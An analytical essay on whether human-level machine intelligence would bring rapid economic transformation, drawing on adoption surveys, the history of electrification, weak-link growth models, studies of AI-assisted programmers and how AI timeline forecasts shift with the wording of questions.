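Unreliability causes much of the trouble at the product stage. An agent that scores 70 per cent on a test might succeed at the same seven out of ten tasks every time, or it might have a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task. A firm could give the first agent the seven tasks it can do and keep the other three. The second would complete five tasks in a row only 17 per cent of the time. Narayanan reports that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between the two. The team also measured whether agents cope with small changes in their surroundings, can tell whether they have succeeded, and fail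 in ways that people can undo. Across models from a period of about two years, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that an agent can currently have any two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, do high-stakes work, or work without a person.

Early adoption takes time because people have to find out what a new tool is good for. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out that almost a year after "thinking" models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used one on any given day. In medicine, liability and trust add to the delay. Most American doctors told their professional association that they used AI, but this included uses such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in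 2024. A doctor who followed bad advice from a machine could face a malpractice claim, so a hospital has reason to keep the doctor in charge even if the machine is right more often.

Laws and institutions can be even slower to change, because changing them takes collective action. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. Clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years and require thousands of participants. If a drug takes 5 years to discover and 10 to test, a machine that discovered it instantly would cut the total from 15 years to 10, and a more intelligent machine would not reduce it further.

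HLMI would remove some of these delays by definition. A machine that failed unpredictably three times in ten would not do the task better than a worker, so any machine that met Grace and colleagues' definition would already be reliable. It could also build the products and train the staff, since those are tasks too. But it could not grant itself a medical licence, take over a doctor's legal responsibility or complete a ten-year trial in one year. The case for a slow transformation after HLMI therefore depends mostly on law, liability and trust, and much less on the failings of present agents, which Narayanan discusses at length in his keynote.

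### How factories took up electricity

The standard historical example is the electric motor. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, and factories began to use electric power that decade. *We're in 1905*, an essay that draws on the work of the economic historian Paul David, reports that the motors worked well by the 1890s, yet productivity growth did not speed up until the 1920s. David and his colleague Gavin Wright put trend productivity growth at 1.5 per cent a year from 1899 to 1914 and 5.1 per cent from 1919 to 1929. Over ten years, the first rate raises productivity by 16 per cent and the second by 64 per cent.

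Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because their buildings were designed for steam. A steam engine turned one central shaft, which drove every machine through belts and pulleys. Machines had to stand close to the shaft, so owners built factories several storeys high. When electricity came, most owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the rest of the layout, which saved some fuel but changed little about the work. The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, and stop one without stopping the others. But that usually required a new factory, and owners had little reason to abandon one that still ran. It took until around 1920 for electric motors to supply about half of the power in American factories.

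Narayanan uses the example to show that a technology can work for decades before firms reorganise around it. The comparison with HLMI is imperfect, partly because electricity became cheaper and motors improved over those forty years, so some of the delay was a wait for better technology. Unlike a motor, a machine able to do every human task could also design the factory that would make the best use of it, negotiate the contracts and supervise the builders. Much office work also needs no new building. The comparison is closest for industries with expensive, long-lasting equipment, such as power, transport and heavy manufacturing.

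### What businesses report in 2026

The United States Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 per cent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 per cent in late 2025, when the question covered only the production of goods and services. In November 2025 the bureau widened the question to cover any business function. On the wider question, the share rose from 17.3 per cent that month to 24.6 per cent in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) puts the latest figure for firms with at least 250 staff at 40.7 per cent.

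*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports much wider use. In its survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69 per cent of the firms were using AI. The two surveys used different questions and covered different firms, and a simple count of businesses gives a corner shop as much weight as a bank.

Both found very little effect so far. In the Census Bureau's supplement for the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 per cent of businesses said that AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, while 2.3 per cent said it had raised employment and 2.0 per cent said it had reduced it. Nine in ten of the executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Over the next three, the executives expected AI to raise productivity at their own firms by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent,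 and to reduce employment by 0.7 per cent. Those gains are less than 0.5 per cent a year for productivity and less than 0.3 per cent a year for output, compared with Davidson's threshold of 30 per cent a year for explosive growth.

One reason is that people who use AI do not use it much. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but use averaged only an hour and a half a week. Narayanan's slides cite an earlier estimate that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. That would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. The second range follows from the first if AI makes people 25 per cent more productive while they use it. On the same assumption, using AI for an hour and a half in a 40-hour week would raise productivity by about 0.9 per cent.

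These figures are good evidence that firms can use capable models and still notice no change in their results. They are much weaker evidence about HLMI, because most of the three years the executives reported on came before the agents of 2026, and none of their firms had a system that could do every job. The surveys also sample only existing firms, so their reports of unchanged staff numbers can't capture the effects of competitors founded later. Respondents' forecasts depend on their guesses about future AI.

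Researchers at Google DeepMind offer a different explanation for the lack of economic change. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that economic transformation depends on how well AI agents coordinate as well as on how skilled they are. Imas describes the wider economy as "almost remarkably unchanged" despite exponential gains in what agents can do, and thinks it is a mistake to study agents one at a time. Companies compete as organisations, and the difficulty of coordinating many workers does much to limit their size. Agents that cooperated well enough could lift that limit. If this is right, economic statistics could stay flat for some time and then change quickly. Imas expects the effects to appear in wages before employment or market structure, so a survey about headcount could miss the first signs.

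### Work that people want from people

Grace and colleagues' surveys define HLMI in a way that excludes any advantage that comes simply from being human, so HLMI could arrive while every juror was still a person. Defendants have a right to be judged by other citizens, and a machine would not be a citizen even if it weighed the evidence more accurately.

Performance is different because demand for it depends on taste. Computers have played chess better than any human for decades, yet people still follow human champions because they enjoy watching a person do something difficult. Demand for human care depends only partly on taste. A machine might lift a patient, watch for infection and work out a dose better than a nurse, but the patient might still want company from someone who chose to be there. Nobody knows how much people would pay for that company if machine care were excellent and nearly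 free.

Work of this kind may keep people employed without slowing much else. Concerts by human musicians, for example, do not limit how many chips a factory can make. Pascual Restrepo (2025), in a chapter for a volume on the economics of transformative AI, distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which growth requires, from "supplementary" work, which it does not. In his model, the economy automates all the bottleneck work and may leave some of the supplementary work to people. Output then grows with computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

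The effect is larger where other work has to wait for a human-only task. If the law requires a person to approve each drug, building or loan, the number of qualified people and the hours they work limit how fast everything that depends on their approval can proceed. A legislature could change that rule, or the rule about juries, but not an audience's preference for human performers.

### New firms, rivals and fast chatbots

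In February 2026 the trading firm Citadel Securities argued that AI may improve itself quickly while institutions remain slow to adopt it. The usual economic reply is Schumpeterian displacement, a term that appears in the title of a blog post on Citadel's argument, *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026). Joseph Schumpeter described how new companies drive out old ones, so an economy can change even if most of its existing companies never do. Owners of old factories delayed electrification because they had to replace their factories, but a new company has nothing to replace. With HLMI, the new companies could consist almost entirely of machines. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can acquire every human ability, including managing other AIs.

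HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it would have that ability. AI Snake Oil is extremely sceptical that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers, so some of the disagreement is about whether such machines will exist, not what would follow if they did. If they do, a company of machine workers would skip the retraining and the reorganisation, but it would still need licences, premises, a legal owner and customers who trusted it. The reply is therefore persuasive for software, design and marketing, where a newcomer needs little permission, but much less so for hospitals and power stations.

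Narayanan thinks a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian even if the AI had good aims, and he wants policy to prevent it. This may be a good reason to forbid such companies, but it does not show that every country will, and he says that preventing it will take hard political work. The prediction of a slow transformation therefore depends partly on governments choosing to keep it slow.

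Competition could make that choice harder. A company that cut its costs with machine workers could undercut its rivals until they did the same, and governments similarly worry about falling behind one another. AI Snake Oil replies that being first to build AGI would give no country a lasting lead, because knowledge of how to build models spreads within months. In May 2025 it estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones in models, but that China was significantly further behind in cloud computing, digitisation and workforce training, which help a country put AI to use. This is a reasonable objection to a race for AGI, but it also gives governments a strong motive to speed up adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend. That motive makes a delay of several decades less likely.

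The rapid uptake of chatbots is weaker evidence than it first appears. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. A popular chart compares this with the growth of Facebook and Instagram, which were of little use until a person's friends had joined, and Spotify, which at first admitted people by invitation only. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add that ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million users a year later, so growth fell from about 50 million users a month to about 8 million. Trying a chatbot is also much easier than changing how a company works. They accept that instant access probably made AI spread slightly faster. HLMI might reduce the delay more than instant access did, since an employer could explain a job to it as to a new colleague instead of learning to operate it.

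Narayanan and Kapoor think their position is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without people. They still expect slow trials, laws and institutions to hold such systems back, but Narayanan presents his framework as correct "unless and until" something like this breaks the pattern. The recent doubling of Anthropic's pace of progress bears on that condition more directly than any survey of adoption. Narayanan was still arguing for his framework in October 2026, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

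### Whether the change would be slow or small

If AI multiplied world output by ten over forty years, it would add about 5.9 per cent a year to growth. If it instead raised output by 20 per cent over three years and then raised it no further, it would add about 6.3 per cent a year during those three years. The two cases would be hard to tell apart in the statistics for the first three years, although only the first would be comparable to an industrial revolution.

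Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare technologies in a similar way. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until almost everyone had one. Output per hour stayed higher, but its growth returned to the old rate. The dynamo led to further inventions, and the microscope made research more productive, so their effects on growth lasted longer. Any of these kinds of technology can spread quickly or slowly, so the speed of AI's adoption does not show which kind it is.

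Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's case supports only the claim that change would be slow. Old buildings, untrained staff, cautious insurers and outdated laws delay the gains without shrinking them, unless a country keeps its restrictions permanently. Electrification, for example, was a large change that came late. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, objects to the name because Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives might leave most of their big decisions to AI, which would be an enormous change however long it took. *AI is not normal technology* similarly argues that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this does not mean AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

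They give other reasons to expect a small change. Some tasks have limits that no intelligence can overcome. Nobody will forecast the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny errors grow too quickly, and Narayanan thinks a surprising number of tasks have such limits. In law and scientific research, rivals may use AI to compete by producing more filings and papers, with little benefit to anyone else. AI Snake Oil notes that even the internet barely affected GDP, and answers "Maybe" to whether AGI could bring growth of 10 per cent a year. It expects the weakest sector to hold back the rest, a claim about the tasks that machines leave to people.

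Limits on superhuman performance only slightly weaken the main economic argument for a transformation, which requires machines that work about as well as people and whose numbers can be increased by spending more money. A machine farmer would only have to farm as well as a human farmer at lower cost, even if it could not predict next year's weather. Wasteful competition is a better reason to expect small gains, since more machine lawyers could just lead to more lawsuits, but it is hard to see how this would apply to food, housing or medicine.

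AI that causes a slow transformation can still count as TAI, because Karnofsky's rough definition sets no minimum speed and AI can precipitate a transition long before the transition is complete. By that definition, Narayanan expects a transformation, and he disagrees with Karnofsky mainly about its timing and whether HLMI would mark its start. By a definition that requires growth of 30 per cent a year, he would probably say that a transformation will not happen. Forecasters cannot settle this disagreement by asking only whether HLMI exists.

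## How much the tasks left to people would hold back output

Whether HLMI would be enough for a transformation depends partly on which tasks it leaves to people. Machines that met Grace and colleagues' definition could do every task, so almost no work would have to wait for a person. Zhang and colleagues' definition requires only a little over 90 per cent of tasks, and the AI Futures Project's covers only cognitive ones. Under either definition, some tasks would still need people, and those tasks might limit how fast everything else gets done. A builder whose machines draw up plans, order materials and fill in permit forms within seconds still can't hand over a house until an electrician has wired it.

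### The ceiling on output

How much the tasks left to people would hold back output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task's output can make up for less of another's. If σ is 0, more of one task's output adds nothing without more of the others', as with extra plans but no extra wiring. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task would make total output unlimited. Between 0 and 1, every task is essential, but a plentiful one can partly make up for a scarce one.

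For an economy with many equally important tasks, economists write output *Y* as

*Y* = (average of *x*^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks)^(σ/(σ−1))

where *x* is the amount of each task that gets done. When σ is below 1, the inner exponent is negative. A task in unlimited supply then adds nothing to the average, and the scarce tasks determine the result.

Suppose that people start by doing everything, with *L* workers spread evenly, so that *x* = *L* for each task and *Y* = *L*. Machines then take over all but a share *m* of the tasks and supply theirs without limit, so those terms drop to zero. All *L* workers move into the remaining tasks, which raises *x* there to *L*/*m*. The average becomes *m* × (*L*/*m*)^((σ−1)/σ), and raising it to the outer power gives

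*Y* = *L* × *m*^(−1/(1−σ)).

Output can therefore rise by a factor of at most *m*^(−1/(1−σ)), however good the machines become at their own tasks.

| Share of tasks left to people | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 | 4 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 times | 27 | 100 | 2,150 |
| 5% | 20 times | 72 | 400 | 21,700 |

These figures are limits on the size of the economy, which could reach them slowly or quickly. Growing tenfold over 50 years would take growth of about 4.7 per cent a year. At 30 per cent a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, the economy would reach a tenfold ceiling in less than nine years. After that, output could grow only as people got better at the remaining tasks or machines took over more of them.

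By Muehlhauser's figures, world output per person rose at least threefold between 1800 and 1900, and more than thirtyfold between 1800 and 2000. If machines left people half of all tasks, the gains could thus be roughly those of the nineteenth century. If they left a tenth, the gains could approach those of both centuries together.

### Which assumptions are doubtful

Two of the assumptions probably make the ceiling too high. Machines need energy, materials and land, so they cannot supply anything without limit. Also, not every displaced worker can move into the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there. A redundant solicitor cannot learn to wire houses in a month, and some never will. Over a decade, the assumption about workers looks more doubtful than the one about machines. It also raises the ceiling a great deal, because moving the workers alone multiplies output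 by 1/*m*, which is the whole gain when σ is near 0.

A calculation by Jones and Tonetti gives an idea of how much it matters whether displaced workers move to other work. They suppose that cognitive work earns a third of GDP and that machines take over all of it and can do unlimited amounts, while everything else stays the same. With σ at 0.3, output rises by only 19 per cent. If the displaced workers moved into physical work and were equally good at it, the same formula would give 48 per cent. If the machines already in use elsewhere also became unlimited, output would reach 3.2 times its old level. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) also reports a rise of 19 per cent, but for AI that replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2 and no workers move.

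Other assumptions make the ceiling too low. The formula assumes people get no faster at the tasks left to them, although an electrician with a good diagnostic system might finish twice as many houses. It also treats *m* as fixed, an assumption that people who expect rapid growth reject. The formula gives every task equal weight too, but this matters less because *m* could stand for a share of wages instead of a count.

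The formula also starts from an economy without machines, but the adjustment for today's economy is small. If *m* is the share of today's human work still left to people, and labour earns two thirds of income, the ceilings for σ = 0.3 rise by about a fifth.

### Weak links

The economic argument behind the formula builds on William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly take up more of it. Farming, the standard example, became so productive that it now accounts for very little of a rich country's income. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and concluded that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

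In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Workers are left with fewer and fewer tasks, yet growth stays steady and labour still earns about two thirds of income, because their tasks are scarce and therefore expensive. Growth explodes only if machines take over every task, although automating a large enough part of production and research could suffice if σ were exactly 1.

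Charles Jones, one of the three, has since built much of his work on AI around what he calls weak links, after the link that determines the strength of a chain. He often cites computers as evidence. A desktop machine has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. In the United States, payments for the use of computers fell from about 4.3 per cent of business income around 2000 to 3.0 per cent recently, even as computing power multiplied. This share should fall if σ is below 1, because the price of computing then falls faster than its use grows.

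Estimates of σ are rough. Most economists have measured a related number, how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies with a mean of 0.3, a recent paper that found 0.4 to 0.5, and another that found 0.5 to 0.7. These figures should overstate σ, since firms facing cheap machines can also switch whole tasks from people to machines, and Jones and Tonetti settle on 0.3. With a tenth of tasks left to people, the ceiling on output is 27 times its present level if σ is 0.3 and over 2,000 times if σ is 0.7. All the estimates come from periods when automation was gradual, so they are a weak guide to an economy in which most human work has suddenly become cheap.

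Jones and Tonetti also tried to measure past values of *m*. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. By this count, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year on average. If labour's share of income holds steady, output per worker grows at roughly that rate divided by 1 − σ, or 2.4 per cent a year, which is close to the actual US rate. This match depends on ChatGPT's estimates, however. If machines really took over tasks half as fast, Jones and Tonetti's minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

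By the same arithmetic, explosive growth of 30 per cent a year with σ at 0.3 would require machines to take over about 17 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year, ten times the historical rate. Even in computer manufacturing, one of the fastest-automating industries that Jones and Tonetti studied, the rate was 4.2 per cent.

Jones and Tonetti's projections vary widely with this rate. If automation continues as it has across private business, income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than on the old trend. Their draft from a month earlier gave 19 per cent, and they describe all their numbers as preliminary. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Income can become infinite in the model because it leaves out land and energy.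 Weak links delay the acceleration in both cases, but they prevent it permanently only if some of them always need people.

### Two studies of programmers

Software is a good place to look for weak links because AI now writes a lot of code, while people still check much of it and decide what to release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They combined public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools between 2022 and 2026, and matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

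The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

| Stage of production | Output after adopting the tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work at the later stages. The pattern fits an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the effort people add to it. That estimate is close to the figure Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, though it comes from a single industry.

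Gains could also shrink from one stage to the next if AI makes it easy to write long-winded code or save trivial changes. The early stages would then look more productive than they are, and 0.25 would be too low. The evidence from users doesn't settle whether this is happening. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications overall across four app marketplaces, but no rise in how much people used new applications in the three months after launch. Either many of the new applications were poor, or people were slow to find the good ones. The study also leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't need to find customers.

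*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

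AI may not have caused all of that. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, using developers whose AI use did not change in the same months as a baseline. Their main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46 times. The true effect across the company could be anywhere from 1.46 to 2.09 times, because they cannot tell how much AI contributed to changes that affected everyone at once. The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

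Review was the bottleneck. The number of pull requests at the company tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The company coped mainly by automating review too. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that got automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise.

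The company therefore reduced the work left to people within a year, which the simplest version of the formula does not allow for. It is unclear whether this was a real gain, because counting changes that were later undone is a crude way to measure quality. If machine review misses faults that take years to appear, the company has only postponed some of the human work. Pull requests are also an intermediate product, and Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that doubling them need not double the software that reaches customers.

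### Whether the leftover share would shrink

Bayesian Investor accepts most of Jones's model but argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Jones and Tonetti list work that people may still be doing for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth depends on. This forecast relies on general-purpose robots arriving around the end of the decade, which Bayesian Investor considers realistic because robots' software can already learn well enough and the remaining obstacles are ordinary hardware engineering. Any remaining limits on growth would then come mostly from things like energy.

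This is one blogger's forecast, and its weakest part is the step from software to hardware. Progress on cognitive benchmarks has been very fast, but a robot also needs motors, hands and batteries. The objection is right, though, that the dispute is about how soon capable, cheap robots will follow HLMI. Someone who expects them within a few years can accept a σ of 0.3 and still expect explosive growth.

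*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect the leftover share to shrink. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern. In practice, the largest profits would come from automating whatever tasks hold everything else back, so inventors would concentrate on those. Coey also suggests extending the model with digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. He concedes that proposing such extensions is much easier than building them.

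The software company's experience supports Coey's point, because code review became the bottleneck and within months machines were doing most of it. But code review is a digital task, and the company could automate it without anyone else's permission. An electrician's work is physical, and in many places the law requires a licence for it. Bottlenecks like this also attract investment, but they will take longer to remove.

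In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht reports a related argument by Trammell and Patel and finds it plausible. They think capital will replace labour easily once robots can do enough of what workers do, even if this was hard in the past. In the formula, their claim is mainly that *m* will fall, so it is compatible with low estimates of σ from earlier decades.

It may take a long time to tell from growth statistics who is right. Jones and Tonetti simulated three futures: machines eventually take over every task, 3 per cent of tasks always need people, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. When automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth is practically the same in all three for the next 75 years. Direct evidence about the hardest tasks, such as the price and reliability of a robot that can rewire an old house, would be available much sooner.

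### Strict and loose definitions

If HLMI means that machines can do every task, inferring TAI from it is more reliable, but HLMI would arrive later. The only tasks left to limit output would be those that customers or the law reserve for people. However, forecasters would have to estimate when machines will be able to do the very last tasks.

Looser definitions of HLMI describe an earlier event and weaken the link to TAI. Jones and Tonetti treat cognitive work as half of what labour earns, so HLMI that covers only cognitive tasks would leave people about half of today's work. With σ at 0.3, output could rise 2.7 times before physical work stopped it from rising further, and growth of 30 per cent a year would reach that limit in less than four years. Karnofsky's jobs condition for TAI has the same weakness, since jobs that earn half of all wages are enough to meet it. For output to rise further,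 the machines would have to be good enough at designing robots to reduce the physical work left to people.

Changing the definition of HLMI shifts uncertainty between technology and economics but doesn't remove it. Suppose a forecaster gives strict HLMI a 30 per cent chance by some year, and thinks it 95 per cent likely to count as TAI. The chance of TAI by that route is about 29 per cent. If the same forecaster gives a looser HLMI a 60 per cent chance by that year but only a 50 per cent chance of counting as TAI, the chance of TAI is 30 per cent. AI researchers are the right people to ask about the strict definition, where nearly all the doubt is about technology, but surveying them can settle only part of the question under the looser one, where much of the doubt is about economics.

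A definition based on a percentage of tasks also doesn't specify how many of the remaining tasks are bottlenecks in Restrepo's sense. A definition that named the abilities machines still lacked would be more useful for predicting growth than one that raised the threshold from 90 to 95 per cent.

The ceiling that the tasks left to people place on output does not apply equally to AI's other effects. Conversable Economist suggests that medical research with AI might give people now alive several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more than the effect on GDP. Jones warns that weak links may bring the dangers of AI sooner even while they delay the benefits, because breaking a single link can be enough to break the chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would leave most human work untouched, but someone could use it to attack the financial system. A government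 worried about that kind of harm might need to act before AI meets even the loosest definition of HLMI.

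## What forecasts show when the definition changes

AI researchers' forecasts do not follow the expected pattern, in which a harder milestone gets a later date and two versions of the same milestone get the same date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in 2025, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50 per cent chance of full automation of labour by 2116. Earlier rounds of the survey found a similar gap.

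| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

### Two questions about nearly the same event

Respondents forecast full automation of labour 69 years later than HLMI, although the definitions imply that it should come no later. The HLMI question covered every task, while the question on full automation covered every occupation, and occupations consist of tasks. Full automation might even come slightly earlier, because it requires only that someone could build the machines.

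The two dates come from separate groups, with 1,714 people answering the HLMI question and 774 answering the one about occupations, so no respondent had to reconcile them. The survey team say they do not know what caused the gap, but they suggest a few possibilities. Respondents may not think of tasks and occupations as closely connected. The instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption appeared only in the HLMI question. Before answering, the people asked about occupations also gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated.

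The assumption about disruption probably explains little. Suppose researchers thought that, without disruption, there would be a 90 per cent chance of full automation by 2116. To lower that to 50 per cent, they would have to think there was about a 44 per cent chance of a disruption bad enough to prevent it. That seems too pessimistic for a typical researcher.

The preparation is a more likely explanation. Someone who has just tried to picture the last job machines will master, perhaps a midwife's or a judge's, has a hard case in mind, whereas someone who reads "every task" may think only of typical tasks.

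The word "labour" may also lead people to think about adoption, although both questions told them not to. Sarma and colleagues write that the 2116 date requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the question excluded deployment. They also contrast that date with Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions", a much easier milestone that this survey did not use. Respondents answering quickly can mix up the questions too, since even people who study forecasts do. Only 7.6 per cent of those surveyed said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

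If the list of occupations reminded people of hard cases they would otherwise have missed, 2116 is the more considered answer, but 2047 is the better guide to what machines will be able to do if the word "labour" made people think about hiring and law. The survey team report no experiment that separates the two explanations. Researchers could easily run one by asking some people about full automation without the list of occupations and asking others both questions side by side.

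### Years or probabilities

The survey did test one effect of wording. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, estimated the number of years until a milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of having happened. The other half estimated the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Respondents who estimated years gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 17 years, by about 2040, while those who estimated probabilities gave it the same chance within 34 years, by about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups. The surveys of 2016 and 2022 found the same effect. It cannot explain the gap between HLMI and full automation of labour, because every question about timing was asked in both forms.

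Seventeen years is more than the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between 2022 and 2023. That move was still real, since both surveys used both forms of the question, and even the later of the two 2023 figures was sooner than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. But a journalist who compared answers to one form in one survey with answers to the other form in another could easily report a dramatic change of opinion that hadn't happened.

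The analysis of survey answers adds some uncertainty. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgment. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues reported median answers for full automation of labour of 50 years for a 10 per cent chance, 100 for an even chance and 200 for a 90 per cent chance. The median answer puts an even chance in 2116, whereas the combined curve for the same survey puts it in 2136. The round numbers also suggest that many people were guessing.

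Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI in these surveys hardly moved, so the expected wait shortened by about as much time as had passed. Then, in little more than a year, the wait fell from 37 years to 24. This differs from the pattern critics of AI forecasts sometimes describe, in which human-level AI is always about 20 years away. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of past predictions that found something like that pattern, though in a small dataset.

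The 2023 dates show what researchers believed that autumn, and they are no longer the newest in the series. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists another round in 2024, whose results appear in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Some of the 2024 answers already look outdated too. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that the median respondent expected AI to solve a long-standing maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

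### A panel that forecast both capability and impact

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more useful for comparing definitions, because the same people forecast both what AI will be able to do and how much it will matter. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AGI was to exist before 2100, as decided by a panel vote, and in what year it would arrive if it did. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance and a median year of 2050. The panel's superforecasters, who have exceptionally accurate records on other questions, gave 80 per cent and 2047.

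The 2050 date is not directly comparable with the survey's 2047 for HLMI, because it applies only if AGI arrives this century, and the experts saw a one in five chance that it would not. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives the overall probability.

| By | Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

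If the overall chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50 per cent in about 2057 or 2058. This is approximate because the median answers to different questions may come from different people. Still, leaving out the condition makes the experts' AGI forecast look seven or eight years earlier than it was.

In the same weeks, the panel forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale of inventions. On average, the experts gave these chances:

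- 35 per cent for level 8, alongside electricity
- 24 per cent for level 9, alongside agriculture
- 11 per cent for level 10, a new epoch for the planet.

The superforecasters' answers were almost the same as the experts'. Both groups had raised their estimates since the summer of 2025. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

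The two sets of answers show that the panel does not think AGI is necessary for a very large change. The experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, but only about a 21 per cent chance that AGI will exist by then. Even if AGI were certain to bring AI to at least level 9, about 14 of the 35 percentage points would have to come from futures without AGI. Those futures have a probability of about 79 per cent, so the chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040 if AGI does not exist by then is at least 14/79, or about 18 per cent.

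This calculation mixes averages with medians, so the 18 per cent is rough. The panel also forecast when a majority of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. Some experts may therefore have been picturing futures in which AGI existed but most of the panel did not yet agree that it did. The institute has previously corrected a report that presented forecasts of what panel members would say as plain probabilities, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel.

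### How much growth experts expect from capable machines

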